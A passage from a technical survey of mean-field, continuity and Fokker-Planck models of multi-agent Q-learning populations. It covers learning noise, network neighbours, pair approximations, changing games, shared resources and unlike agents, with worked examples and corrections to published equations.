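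The same calculation explains a finding from 2020. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the game in which Macs are the better choice once a third of the population has one, and started with about 28% on Macs. Cross learners and gradient learners all ended at Windows, as one would expect, but Q-learners all ended at Macs. Hu and colleagues concluded that Q-learners are less sensitive to where they start. But with the τ of 2 that they used, the condition has only one solution, at 98% Macs, so the starting point could not have affected the final state. When τ is above about 3.1, there is a second lasting state in which most of the population has Windows, and Q-learners can get stuck there too.

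The condition can also have no solution if the rewards jump. In the El Farol game with τ = 2, 88% of agents would go to an uncrowded bar and 12% to a crowded one. The bar is crowded when attendance is 60% or more, so neither 88% nor 12% attendance is a solution. Attendance instead stays near the jump, and in the 2020 study it stabilised at around 60%.

### A better product that first loses ground

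A resting point does not show how the population reaches it, and the early trend can be misleading. In a 2022 study, Hu and colleagues ran the product-choice game with varied starting Q-values, τ = 3 and α = 0.05. About 25% of the agents chose Macs at the start, more than the 20% needed to make Macs the better product. Yet the share of Macs fell for about 50 steps before gradually rising. The density equation reproduced this dip, while the replicator equation predicted a rapid rise from the start.

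As in the version with changing rules, the cause is that agents seldom try a Mac, so their Mac estimate rises more slowly than their Windows estimate. To see how long this can last, we can take a homogeneous population where every agent has a Q-value of −0.366 for Macs and 0 for Windows, and so chooses a Mac with probability 0.25.

When the two equations are solved from this start, the share of Macs falls to about 8% after about 80 rounds. By then the Windows estimate has reached its true value and stopped rising, while the Mac estimate is still far too low and rising. The share of Macs gets back to 25% only after about 200 rounds, and then rises quickly. Someone who stopped the simulation at round 100 would wrongly conclude that the population had settled on Windows.

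Hu and colleagues traced the dip to τ by drawing the arrows for homogeneous populations at several values of τ. With τ at 1 or below, populations that start with negative Q-values move almost straight to the resting point. At higher values of τ, those that start with a higher Q-value for Macs still go there directly. But if the Q-value for Windows starts higher, it first rises sharply and then falls slowly, and the population stays with Windows for a long time. They then lowered τ in a simulation of the varied population, keeping the starting Q-values and the learning rate the same, and the dip disappeared.

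In the homogeneous example, the dip disappears once τ is below about 2.2. With τ = 1, the same Q-values make each agent choose a Mac with probability 0.41 instead of 0.25. More agents try Macs, and each Mac is worth more because more agents have one, so the Mac estimate rises more than twice as fast as the Windows estimate from the first round. Lowering τ therefore helps partly by increasing the number of agents who choose Macs in the first round.

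The drawback of this remedy is that at τ = 1 about 17% of choices are still Windows computers after learning has finished, whereas at τ = 3 almost everyone ends up with a Mac. A designer who can change τ over time could start with a low τ, so that agents try both products, and raise it once their estimates are good.

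## Adding noise when learning steps are large or opponents are few

The continuity equation moves every agent by its average update, so agents that start with the same Q-values continue to share the same values. Wang and colleagues note that their version neglects the fluctuations around this average. In simulations, agents that start together drift apart. In a very large population, random differences between agents' updates average out in the population state, but they still spread the agents over parameter space. This spread can change the actions the population chooses.

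Two sources of randomness remain however large the population is. Each agent picks its action at random, and if it plays a few random opponents instead of the whole population, its reward also depends on whom it meets. Commuters face only the first, because everyone on the old road has the same travel time, while agents who hunt stags with one random partner a day face both.

### The variance of one update

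Suppose an agent chooses an action with probability π, plays m random opponents and learns from its average payoff. Let r be the expected payoff, s² the variance of the payoff from a single game, and d = r − Q the amount by which the agent's Q-value is too low. The Q-value changes by α(d + e) if the agent chooses the action and stays the same otherwise, where e is the average payoff minus r. Because the m payoffs are independent, e has mean 0 and variance s²/m.

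The average change is απd, which is the drift. The average squared change is α²π(d² + s²/m). Subtracting the square of the average change gives the variance:

Var(ΔQ) = α²[d²π(1 − π) + πs²/m].

The d² part comes from the agent's own choice and vanishes once the Q-value is right, while the s² part comes from the opponents and remains. For the commuter who takes the old road with probability 0.73 and finds it 11 minutes slower than expected, only the d² part applies. At α = 0.1 it gives a standard deviation of 0.49 minutes, the same as the earlier calculation for one round per morning.

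The agent's luck also links its two Q-values. A round never changes both, so the product of the two changes is always zero. Their covariance, which is the average product minus the product of the averages, is therefore

Cov(ΔQ₁, ΔQ₂) = −α²π₁π₂d₁d₂.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, each Q-value is 1 below its action's expected payoff, and the agent plays so many opponents that the payoff variance s²/m is negligible. Each round raises the chosen action's Q-value by α and leaves the other unchanged. The sum of the Q-values always rises by α, while the gap between them changes by +α or −α with equal probability, so the change in the gap has variance α². A model with the correct variance for each Q-value but no covariance would give α²/2. This error matters because the gap determines a softmax learner's policy.

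### From one agent's luck to the density

Leung, Hu and Leung (2022), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, derived these formulas for any number of actions and built a population model on them. They describe each agent by a stochastic differential equation, which is a differential equation with a random part:

dQ = v dt + B dW.

Here v lists the drifts απⱼ(rⱼ − Qⱼ), and W is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose movement over a time t follows a bell curve with variance t. The table B scales and mixes the random movements so that one round has the variances and covariances above. The model replaces the agent's real jumps with bell-curve jumps that have the same averages, variances and covariances. The sum of many real jumps roughly follows a bell curve, even though each of the commuter's jumps is either −1.1 or 0. The replacement is good when α is small enough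 for many jumps to add up before the agent's situation changes.

The matching equation for the density is the Fokker-Planck equation. With σⱼₖ for the covariance of the changes in Qⱼ and Qₖ, and σⱼⱼ for the variance of the change in Qⱼ, it reads

∂p/∂t = −Σⱼ ∂(p vⱼ)/∂Qⱼ + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ ∂²(p σⱼₖ)/∂Qⱼ∂Qₖ.

The first sum is the continuity equation, and the double sum describes diffusion. If agents in every small box jump up or down at random, a crowded box loses more agents to its neighbours than it gains from them, so peaks flatten. The variances stay inside the derivatives because they differ from place to place. Agents leave places with large random jumps sooner, so they collect where the jumps are small.

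The diffusion term needs a factor of ½. With one Q-value, no drift and a constant variance σ per round, the agents' variance should grow by σ each round. Multiplying the diffusion term by Q² and integrating by parts twice gives this rate, ½ × 2σ = σ. Without the ½, the variance would grow twice as fast and the agents would spread about 1.4 times too widely. Geng and colleagues include the factor in their equation for Q-learners on networks. The Q-learning equation printed by Leung and colleagues appears to omit it, although the general formula just above includes it. Their published curves fit their simulations well, so the error is probably only in the printed equation, but anyone who copies it should restore the ½.

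(The earlier derivation for random actions had a curvature term with πd² where the variance has π(1 − π)d². The difference is the square of the drift. An agent that moves steadily by απd each round has a squared change too, but no luck, so it should not spread.)

Diffusion makes the equation slower to solve on a grid. In the product-choice example, boxes 0.015 wide needed up to 20 time steps per round. If diffusion also adds a variance of 0.0075 to each Q-value per round, the simplest finite-volume method needs about 67 steps, and halving the width of the boxes quadruples that number. A particle method only needs a random draw added to each particle's movement. With that noise, the method is almost a simulation of the agents, so one may as well simulate the real learning rule.

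### How the noise depends on α and m

With π = 0.5, d = 1, s² = 1, one opponent and α = 0.1, the Q-value's drift is 0.05 per round. The variance is 0.01 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.0075, so the standard deviation is 0.087, and the random part of the change in a single round is typically larger than the drift.

Drift adds up in proportion to the number of rounds, but luck only in proportion to its square root. The natural period to compare is 1/α rounds, in which an agent closes a good part of its error:

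| α | Rounds | Total drift | Standard deviation of the luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.027 |

The table holds π and d fixed, although they are only roughly constant over such a period. The effect of luck shrinks in proportion to the square root of α. Geng and colleagues describe this as a drift of order α and a diffusion of order α². They therefore dropped the diffusion term, and at α = 0.001 their predictions closely matched simulations of 100 agents.

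While agents are still learning, adding opponents removes only part of the noise. At α = 0.1, the standard deviation per round falls from 0.087 with one opponent to 0.052 with 20, but it can't fall below 0.05 because the agent's own choice of action also adds noise.

Near rest it is the other way round. The Q-values are nearly right, so the agent's choice adds almost no noise, but each new opponent still knocks the Q-value about. Luck adds α²πs²/m to the variance V each round, and learning removes about 2απV. These balance at

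V = αs²/(2m).

The probability π cancels because an agent that seldom takes an action gets fewer random disturbances but also fewer corrections. With s² = 1 and α = 0.1, the Q-values keep a spread of 0.22 for one opponent and 0.05 for 20. The agents stay scattered around the softmax resting point instead of all settling at it. The size of the spread depends only on the ratio α/m, so learning ten times more slowly reduces it as much as meeting ten times as many opponents.

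### Why a spread changes the average choice

Because softmax is nonlinear, agents who overestimate an action do not generally cancel out those who underestimate it. Suppose τ = 2 and every agent's Q-value for the first action is 1 higher than for the second, so each chooses the first with probability 0.88. If the gap is instead 1.5 for half the agents and 0.5 for the other half, their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.73, which average 0.84. The average gap is the same, but the population's choices are closer to an even split.

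Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, works out this effect for agents who sample k random opponents, calculate what each action would earn against that sample, and choose by softmax. For large k, the agents behave as if their rewards included an added "variance premium". With two actions, the less popular one gets the premium, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k and is zero when the actions are equally popular.

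Osawa's agents evaluate both actions from every sample, whereas a Q-learner learns only about the action it takes. The Q-learner is therefore also biased against noisy actions, which is known as the hot stove effect. An agent that has been lucky with an action takes it again and corrects its overestimate, but an unlucky agent avoids the action and keeps its underestimate. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner averages payoffs with true mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, even though the learner weights every payoff equally.

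The Fokker-Planck equation reproduces this bias. Suppose one action has noisy payoffs with mean r, and the other always pays q. At rest, diffusion and drift must cancel at every value of Q. Close to rest, both contain the product π(Q)p(Q), so this product is an ordinary bell curve with mean r and variance V. The density itself is that bell curve divided by π(Q), which means that there are extra agents wherever Q is low and agents seldom try the action. Averaging π over this density gives the share o that takes the noisy action:

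ln(o/(1 − o)) = τ(r − q) − τ²V/2.

Without the last term, this is the softmax resting point. Noise has the same effect as cutting the noisy action's reward by τV/2. If both actions are noisy, each action's reward is cut by τV/2, using that action's own V.

*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) provides an independent check on the formula above. It studies softmax learners who choose between a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. It reports that lone learners end up preferring the safe option once τ exceeds (2 − α)/α. In the formula, the risky option loses its lead of 0.5 when τV/2 = 0.5, or τ = 1/V. In discrete rounds rather than continuous time, V is α/(2 − α) for a single draw, so the two thresholds agree exactly. The threshold is 3 at α = 0.5 and 19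 at α = 0.1.

The bias depends on which payoffs agents see. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that even a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average, and that seeing the payoffs of options not taken increases risk taking. Q-learners that update every action in every round don't show the hot stove effect, so only the effect of the curve remains.

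### Four games with and without diffusion

Leung and colleagues tested their equation on the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, hawk–dove and rock–paper–scissors. They used α = 0.1 and τ = 2, and averaged 100 simulations of 2,000 agents for each setting. All Q-values started at 0 in some runs, and the first action's Q-value started at 1 in others. They compared the average Q-values with the predictions of their equation and of the 2019 model by Hu and colleagues, which has the same drift but no diffusion.

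With one or two opponents per round, the equation with diffusion was closer to the simulations than the 2019 model in every game. The difference was largest in stag hunt and hawk–dove, where the equation with diffusion predicted the level at which the average Q-values settled and the 2019 model was clearly off. The hot stove effect can explain such a gap, since it lowers the average Q-value of a noisy action even when its reward is unchanged.

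The equation with diffusion also did better when every agent played all the others. Leung and colleagues attribute this largely to the covariances, but the 2019 model also omits the variance from the agent's own choice, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

### Why stag hunt is so sensitive

The number of opponents, m, changed where the population ended up. In the stag hunt that Leung and colleagues used, two stag hunters earn 3 each and a lone stag hunter earns 0. A hare hunter earns 2 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter. If a share o of the population hunts stag, stag earns 3o on average and hare earns 1 + o, so the two are equal when o is one half. In the simulations, o settled at one half when m was very large, but at different values when m was small.

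The direction of this change is doubtful. Leung and colleagues write that fewer agents play stag as m increases, which puts the share above one half for small m. But stag is the noisier action. Its payoff varies between 0 and 3, while the payoff for hare varies between 1 and 2, so the variance for stag is nine times as large, and the hot stove effect should push agents towards hare. With these payoffs and settings, the condition for rest becomes

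ln(o/(1 − o)) = 2(2o − 1) − 0.8 o(1 − o)/m,

which has one solution for each m:

| Opponents per round (m) | Share hunting stag at rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 47% |
| infinitely many | 50% |

The share therefore rises with m. The formula passed the check against the risky-option threshold, so the published sentence is more likely to be wrong than the calculation, perhaps because of a mislabelled action. Simulating 2,000 agents takes little time and is worth doing before relying on the direction of this effect.

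The size of the effect is also unusual. To see why, suppose that chance raises the share hunting stag from 50% to 51%. The reward difference has a slope of 2, so stag becomes better by 0.02. With τ = 2, the log-odds rise by 0.04. Near one half, the share changes by o(1 − o) = ¼ of that, or one percentage point. The agents' response reproduces the nudge exactly:

τ × payoff slope × o(1 − o) = 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1.

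If this product is below 1, small deviations from an even split die out, and if it is above 1, they grow, so the even split is unstable. At exactly 1, almost nothing pulls the population back, so a small penalty on stag moves it a long way. This is why the share is still three points short of its limit even with 1,000 opponents.

For a resting point that is not so close to the threshold, the shift caused by noise is roughly

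o(1 − o) × τ²(V₁ − V₂)/2 ÷ (1 − τ × payoff slope × o(1 − o)).

In the hawk–dove game of Leung and colleagues, the payoff for hawk falls relative to dove as hawks become more common. The slope is −3, the divisor is about 2.4, and playing one opponent instead of very many lowers the share of hawks from 40% by only three or four percentage points. In the stag hunt with τ = 1 instead of 2, the share with one opponent would be 47% instead of 22%. A modeller can use this formula before writing any code. If the predicted shift is a fraction of a percentage point, the continuity equation is enough to predict the resting point.

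### When noise decides the outcome

Noise can also matter because the rewards themselves depend on how varied the population is. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study agents that play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and stay with the same partner only if both cooperated. Each agent stores parameters for its policy and shifts them in the direction that raises its reward. Cooperating costs the agent c and gives its partner b. Over the two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

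b × (variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities) − 2c.

Cooperators gain by keeping good partners only if partners differ enough in how likely they are to cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the standard deviation of these probabilities has to exceed about 0.26. If every agent starts with a one-half probability of cooperating, the continuity equation keeps them identical, and they all drift towards defection. In simulations, chance makes their probabilities differ, and a lasting group of cooperators forms if the learning rate is high enough.

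For varied starting populations and a learning rate of α = 0.01, the Fokker-Planck equation closely matched histograms from 30 simulations of 1,000 agents. It became less accurate as the learning rate rose. This is a drawback because the diffusion term is most useful at high learning rates, where Gaussian jumps approximate the real ones poorly.

The equation is also deterministic. Each agent's luck is independent of the others', so the density always evolves the same way from the same start. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse a case where luck causes sudden switches. A learner plays stag hunt against a copy of itself, so both players always have the same luck. It updates after a batch of B games and nearly always takes the action with the higher Q-value. The expected time before it switches actions grows exponentially with (B/α)(G²/σ²),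 where G is the lead of the current action and σ² measures the noise in the comparison. With payoffs of 8 for two stag hunters, 0 for a lone one, 2 for hare against stag and 1 for hare against hare, G²/σ² is about 36 when both hunt stag and 1/64 when both hunt hare, so the pair leaves hare far sooner than stag.

Independent randomness can still move a large population out of the hare state, but in a different way. In this game, stag is the better action once a seventh of the agents hunt it. If noise spreads the Q-values widely enough for that many agents to try stag, the rest follow, and the switch happens at the same time in every run.

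## Changing the equation for networks, changing environments and unlike agents

The continuity equation describes agents who meet at random, play a game that never changes, learn in the same way and affect each other only through rewards. Few real populations meet all of these conditions. Most extensions keep the method of counting agents as they cross the sides of a small box, and change either what the box contains or what the drift depends on.

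### Fixed neighbours

On a network, each agent plays the same few neighbours in every round. The simplest change to the equation keeps the density of single agents and treats the neighbours as a random sample of the population. Chu, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*, for networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, k. They assumed that each neighbour independently picks its action with the population's average probabilities. If 40% of all choices are cooperative, exactly two of an agent's four neighbours cooperate with probability 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² ≈ 0.35. The model weights each possible combination of neighbours' actions by its probability.

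Its predictions matched simulations of 100 Q-learners on lattices and random networks, with k between 2 and 99, α = 0.4 and τ = 2. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, defecting against a cooperator gives b and every other outcome gives 0, agents with fewer neighbours cooperated more. The difference was slight when b was close to 1.

The average drift cannot produce this difference, because neighbours sampled in this way act like k random opponents, whose number does not affect the average update. Wang and colleagues point out that k cancels in their own network model too. What does depend on k is the noise. With b = 2, the earlier formula for noisy rewards gives about 36% cooperation for two neighbours and 34% for very many, and with b = 1.2 the gap is under one percentage point. The published predictions do vary with k, presumably because the program moved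 agents by a separate jump for each combination of neighbours, which preserves the noise. Anyone who solves the averaged equation has to add diffusion to get the same effect. (The printed equation has also lost its minus sign and has the velocity outside the derivative, as in the 2022 model of regret.)

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to more general networks in *A formal model for multiagent Q-learning on graphs*, again combining a mean field with a count of neighbour combinations.

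All of these models ignore how neighbours influence each other. In the stag hunt of Leung and colleagues, stag earns 3s on average and hare 1 + s against an opponent who hunts stag with probability s. Suppose every agent has a single neighbour, and both agents hunt stag with probability 0.9 in half the pairs and 0.1 in the other half. The population average is 0.5, at which both actions earn 1.5, so a model that tracks only the density of single agents predicts no change in the balance between them. But in the first group stag earns 2.7 and hare 1.9, so those agents learn to hunt stag, while in the second group stag earns 0.3 and hare 1.1, so those agents learn to hunt hare.

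Such pairs can arise by chance. A run of luck makes one agent hunt stag more often, which raises its neighbour's reward for hunting stag. The neighbour then hunts stag more often too, which raises the first agent's reward. In a simulation, this appears as neighbourhoods that have settled on different actions.

### Following linked pairs

Physicists handle correlated neighbours with the pair approximation, which tracks linked pairs instead of single agents. Let p(x, y, t) be the density of links with parameters x at one end and y at the other at time t, counting each link once in each direction. In the stag example, half of this density is at (0.9, 0.9) and half at (0.1, 0.1). Under random matching, each of the four combinations of 0.1 and 0.9 would have a quarter.

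One step of the calculation goes as follows:

1. For agents at x, find how their neighbours are distributed: p(y | x) = p(x, y) / ∫ p(x, y) dy.
2. Average the neighbours' policies over that distribution. This gives the reward of each action for an agent at x, which now differs from one x to another.
3. Compute the drift at both ends of each link and move the density:

∂p/∂t = −∇ₓ·(p v(x)) − ∇ᵧ·(p v(y)).

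The approximation is in the third step. The agent at y learns from its own neighbours, and one of them is known to be at x. An exact calculation would need the density of chains of three agents, which depends on the density of chains of four, and so on up to the whole population. Geng and colleagues end this sequence by assuming that a neighbour's neighbours are distributed like the neighbours of any other agent with the same parameters, so that p(z | x, y) ≈ p(z | y).

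This closure has a side effect that is easy to miss. Each end of a link now moves at a speed that depends only on its own parameters. If neighbours start out uncorrelated, so that p(x, y) = p(x)p(y), the equation keeps them uncorrelated forever. It can carry an existing correlation forward but cannot create one. A model of how patches form needs a stricter version that remembers the known neighbour. If an agent at x has k neighbours and one of them is at y, its reward for an action is

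(1/k) × (payoff against y) + ((k − 1)/k) × (average payoff against the neighbours of agents at x).

The two ends then pull on each other, and the pull weakens as k grows.

Tracking the density of pairs of agents instead of single agents doubles the number of dimensions. For Q-learners with two actions, the density covers four Q-values and needs 6.25 million cells at 50 points per axis, so simulating the agents is often easier.

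Learners on a network may also fail to settle. *Convergence and Connectivity* shows that, for Q-learners that update all their Q-values every round, it is sufficient that their exploration rate, 1/τ, exceeds the product of the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix and a measure of how far linked agents' payoffs coincide. For random networks, that eigenvalue is roughly the average number of neighbours. In one game with 5% of all possible links present, an exploration rate below 2 was enough even for more than 150 agents, but with 75% present, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents.

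This condition assumes that agents add up their payoffs over neighbours, so each extra neighbour increases the total payoff at stake. If they instead average the payoffs, as in the models of Chu, Wang and their colleagues, and all have k neighbours, the eigenvalue k cancels with the division by k, so the condition no longer depends on the number of neighbours.

### Games that change state

In a stochastic game, the players' actions determine both their rewards and which game they play next. In *A Pair-Approximation Method for Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Stochastic Games*, Chu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied a population in which every agent plays every other agent and each pair has its own current game. Each agent picks one action per round and uses it against all opponents.

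In one version, two agents who both cooperated in one round play a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 in the next, and all other pairs play one with b = 1.2. Suppose the population cooperates half the time. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.9 then plays the b = 1.5 game in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of its matches, while an agent that cooperates with probability 0.1 plays it in 5%. Although they face the same population, the two agents earn different average rewards for the same action, which a mean field with one reward per action cannot represent.

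The solution is to track p(Q, s, Q′), the proportion of pairs with Q-values Q and Q′ that are currently in game s. Learning moves pairs through the space of Q-values, and the transition rule moves them between games. Pairs are necessary here, even though the network is complete, because two agents share each game.

Chu and colleagues compared this equation with 500 simulations of 1,000 agents at α = 0.4 and found close agreement. The population cooperated more than agents who always played the first game and less than agents who always played the second. For populations of ten, the equation still predicted the average over many runs, but individual runs fluctuated widely.

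### Fast games and slow learning

The agents in that model respond only to immediate rewards. Geng and colleagues let agents keep a separate Q-value for each action in each game and give weight to future rewards. Their pair density has eight dimensions, too many for a grid, but the problem simplifies when α is small. Games change at a rate that does not depend on α, whereas Q-values drift at a rate proportional to α, so the games settle into a steady mix before the Q-values have moved noticeably.

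Their main example has a rich state and a poor state. In both, cooperating costs the agent 0.5 and gives its partner a benefit, which is 5 in the rich state and 1.2 in the poor one. If both cooperate, the next state is rich with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.3. Let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities that both agents cooperate in the rich and the poor state. The long-run share of rounds in the rich state is

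(0.3 + 0.5m₂) / (1 − 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₂).

The long-run share is 80% if both agents always cooperate and 30% if they never do. Any deviation is multiplied by 0.5(m₁ − m₂) each round, so it at least halves, and it disappears in one round if the agents behave alike in both states. Learning is much slower, taking on the order of 1/α = 1,000 updates, so one can insert the long-run share into the drift and drop the game state as a separate variable. In the simulations, the states reached the predicted mix within one time step.

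The simulations had 100 agents on a lattice, with α = 0.001 and future rewards discounted by 0.8 per round. Geng and colleagues report that the population reached full cooperation in both states, as their equation predicted. In a control with a benefit of 1.2 in both states, cooperation did not emerge.

If everyone cooperates, being in the rich state is worth 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 more than being in the poor one. Cooperating raises the chance of the rich state by 0.5, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.52, but lowers the immediate payoff by 0.5. Its Q-value is therefore 1.02 higher than that of defecting. In the control, the two states are worth the same, so the Q-value of cooperating is 0.5 lower.

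But the printed inverse temperature, τ = 1, is inconsistent with full cooperation. With a lead of 1.02, a softmax agent cooperates only 73% of the time, and the lead shrinks as partners cooperate less. Solving for the resting point gives about 45% cooperation, compared with 38% in the control. At τ = 5, both 99% and 8% cooperation are resting points, and the starting Q-values would determine which one the agents reach. The printed τ is probably wrong. This does not undermine the test of the fast-slow method if the predictions and simulations used the same value, but anyone reproducing the result will probably have to search for the right τ.

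Geng and colleagues found that the separation works well for α below about 0.001, but this limit depends on how quickly the states change. A state that typically lasts 1,000 rounds does not change quickly compared with learning at α = 0.001, so the full equation for pairs and states is needed, as it was for Chu and colleagues at α = 0.4.

The number of neighbours also affects how fast an agent learns here, because an agent can update its estimates for a state only in rounds when at least one of its games is in that state. If 30% of games are in the rich state, an agent with one neighbour can update its estimates for that state in 30% of rounds, and an agent with four neighbours can do so in 76%.

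In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues apply the same separation to agents that take the action with the higher Q-value, except for a fixed share of random choices. Because these agents change policy only when the order of their Q-values changes, the space of Q-values divides into a finite number of regions, each with a single steady mix of states.

### A resource that everyone shares

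Sometimes the whole population shares one environment, such as a fishery or a road surface that wears out. The model then needs only one more number, n, to describe the environment, and one equation for how n changes. The density equation uses the current n to compute rewards, and the equation for n uses the population state.

Wang and colleagues built such a model for Q-learners on networks. The resource n runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full), and each round it changes by

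n(1 − n)(θo − (1 − o))/ε,

where o is the share of cooperators, θ the strength of their contribution and ε the slowness of the resource. It grows when o exceeds 1/(1 + θ). In one version, cooperating is the better action when the resource is exhausted, and defecting is better when it is full. With θ = 2, any resting point between the extremes must have one third of agents cooperating, and for their τ of 2 the softmax condition then puts the resource at 63%.

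They compared the predictions with 100 simulations per setting on four types of network:

- random regular graphs, where everyone has the same number of neighbours
- Erdős–Rényi graphs, where each possible link exists with the same probability
- Barabási–Albert graphs, where a few agents have very many neighbours
- random geometric graphs, where agents link to those near them in space

The typical error in the cooperation and resource curves was of the order of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It generally fell as the population grew, and it was larger with an average of four neighbours than with 10 or 16. The error was most visible on the geometric graphs, especially in the resource curves. In these graphs, an agent's neighbours tend to be each other's neighbours too, so a correlated patch has many links to sustain it.

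How fast the resource changed could decide the outcome. Suppose the resource starts at 0.5 and 20% of agents cooperate. At ε = 10 it falls by 0.01 in the first round, but at ε = 0.1 it falls to zero, from which it can never recover, before the agents have time to learn. In a version where a full resource favours cooperation, the population ended with an exhausted resource and little cooperation for ε of 0.1, 2 and 5, and with a full resource and high cooperation for ε = 10. The game states of Geng and colleagues could change fast without the risk of permanent collapse because no state was permanent.

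The drift of Wang and colleagues uses the population's average probability of taking an action in place of the agent's own πⱼ(Q). Their problem does not require this extra assumption, since they derive the correct update first. With this assumption, every agent corrects the same fraction of the error in its Q-value for a given action in each round. The density therefore shifts and narrows but keeps its shape, so a shift and a scale for each action describe it completely.

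Real Q-learners don't behave like this. Suppose two actions both earn 1, with τ = 2 and α = 0.1. All agents estimate the second action's reward correctly, but half estimate the first action's reward as 2 and the other half as 0. The agents who overestimate the first action take it 88% of the time and soon correct their error, while those who underestimate it take it 12% of the time and hardly learn. After 20 rounds, the share taking the first action has fallen from 50% to about 40%. With the averaged probability, both groups learn equally fast and the share stays at 50%. The assumption caused little visible error in the published tests, where the starting Q-values for each action formed a single cluster. Keeping πⱼ(Q) in the drift is safer and makes the equation no harder to write down.

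### Unlike agents

If agents differ in their learning rule or its settings, agents with the same parameters no longer have the same drift. The sign of this is that no single value of α makes the predicted curve fit both the early and late parts of a simulation.

Giving every agent the average settings does not accurately model a population of unlike agents. Suppose half the agents have a learning rate α of 0.02, the other half have 0.28, and all take a given action half the time. After 20 rounds at a constant reward, the slow group still has 82% of its initial error and the fast group has 6%, for an average of 44%. If every agent had the average rate of 0.15, only 22% would remain.

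The repair is to write one density for each type of agent. If type k makes up a fraction wₖ of the population and has density pₖ and drift vₖ, then

∂pₖ/∂t = −∇·(pₖ vₖ(x, o)) for each k, with o = Σₖ wₖ ∫ π(x) pₖ dx.

The types interact only through o. For example, commuters who hear both travel times on the radio have the drift α(rⱼ − Qⱼ), while the others have απⱼ(rⱼ − Qⱼ). Solving the equation for K types takes about K times as much computation as for one, because each type has its own grid but the number of dimensions doesn't change.

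Types may also differ in how they affect others. If a lorry slows the road as much as three cars do, one computes the share of each type on the old road separately and gives the lorries' share three times the weight in the travel time. Communities in a network can also be treated as types, each responding to its own mix of the communities' choices. In simulations for *Convergence and Connectivity*, communities with fewer internal links settled at lower exploration rates than densely linked ones. Using a single density for the whole network would hide this difference.

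Agents can also be divided into types by their number of neighbours. An agent with many links is a neighbour of more agents, so a randomly chosen neighbour is more likely to be one of these. In a network where a few agents have very many links, o should therefore weight each type by its number of links. Wang and colleagues use the plain average, which is accurate when agents with many links behave like those with few.

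If a setting varies continuously, it can become an extra coordinate with zero drift. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* does this with a factor η that scales each agent's learning step. The density is then p(x, η, t) and obeys

∂p/∂t = −∇ₓ·(p η v).

Each agent's η is fixed, so agents never move along the η axis, but the drift v still depends on the whole density, including all values of η. The derivation of this equation is formal, and whether it always has a unique solution is an open question, partly because agents can accumulate at the edges of the parameter space. The extra coordinate also multiplies the size of the grid, so using a few types of agent usually takes less computation.

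### Shocks that hit everyone at once

Random events that affect everyone at once don't average out over a large population the way individual luck does. Suppose an accident on one morning in ten adds 30 minutes to the old road. That adds three minutes to the average drive, and with α = 0.1 and τ = 0.2 the share of commuters on the old road settles at around 44%. After an accident, every driver who was there lowers their estimate of the road by nearly three minutes, and the next morning only about 38% take it.

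In a linear approximation around the resting point, the share keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, whether there are a thousand commuters or a million. If drivers instead had independent breakdowns with the same odds and delay, the share in a town of 100,000 would fluctuate by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. To detect a common shock in simulations, one can therefore increase the population and check whether the differences between runs stop shrinking.

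The density is now random. The continuity equation still holds for any particular sequence of accidents, with rewards that include the shock on the mornings when an accident happens. Each sequence gives its own density, so we have to solve the equation for many sequences to learn how the outcomes vary. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* describes the same structure for infinite populations of agents that share random events, where the agents are independent only conditional on those events.

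Averaging the common shock into the reward gives one curve instead of a family of curves. This is reasonable if α is so small that many shocks happen before estimates change much, because the random movement they cause in the population average shrinks in proportion to the square root of α. A diffusion term can't replace the common shock because it spreads agents out around a predictable average, while the shock moves them together.

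### Agents that copy each other or share weights

An independent learner's drift needs only its own parameters and its rewards. This stops being true if agents imitate, exchange messages or train together.

Suppose each agent regularly looks at another and moves its parameters part of the way towards the other's. The drift then gains a term κ(x̄ − x), where κ is the rate of imitation and x̄ the population's average parameters. The population state o is not enough to compute it, because populations with different parameters can make the same choices. If agents instead copy all of another agent's parameters at once, they jump across the space and never pass through the boxes in between. No drift can describe this, so the equation needs a gain and a loss:

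∂p(x)/∂t = −∇·(p v) + c p(x) ∫ p(y) [w(y→x) − w(x→y)] dy.

Here c is the rate of meetings, and w(y→x) is the probability that an agent at y adopts the parameters of an agent it meets at x. Every gain at one point is a loss at another, so the total stays at 1.

In the extreme case, agents share weights. If a fleet of self-driving cars runs copies of one model and pools its experience, every car always has the same parameters, and a few ordinary equations describe them all. But the fleet is then one large learner instead of many small ones. Each update changes every car's route choice at once, so the learner causes much of the change in traffic that it then has to learn about.

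### Populations of language models

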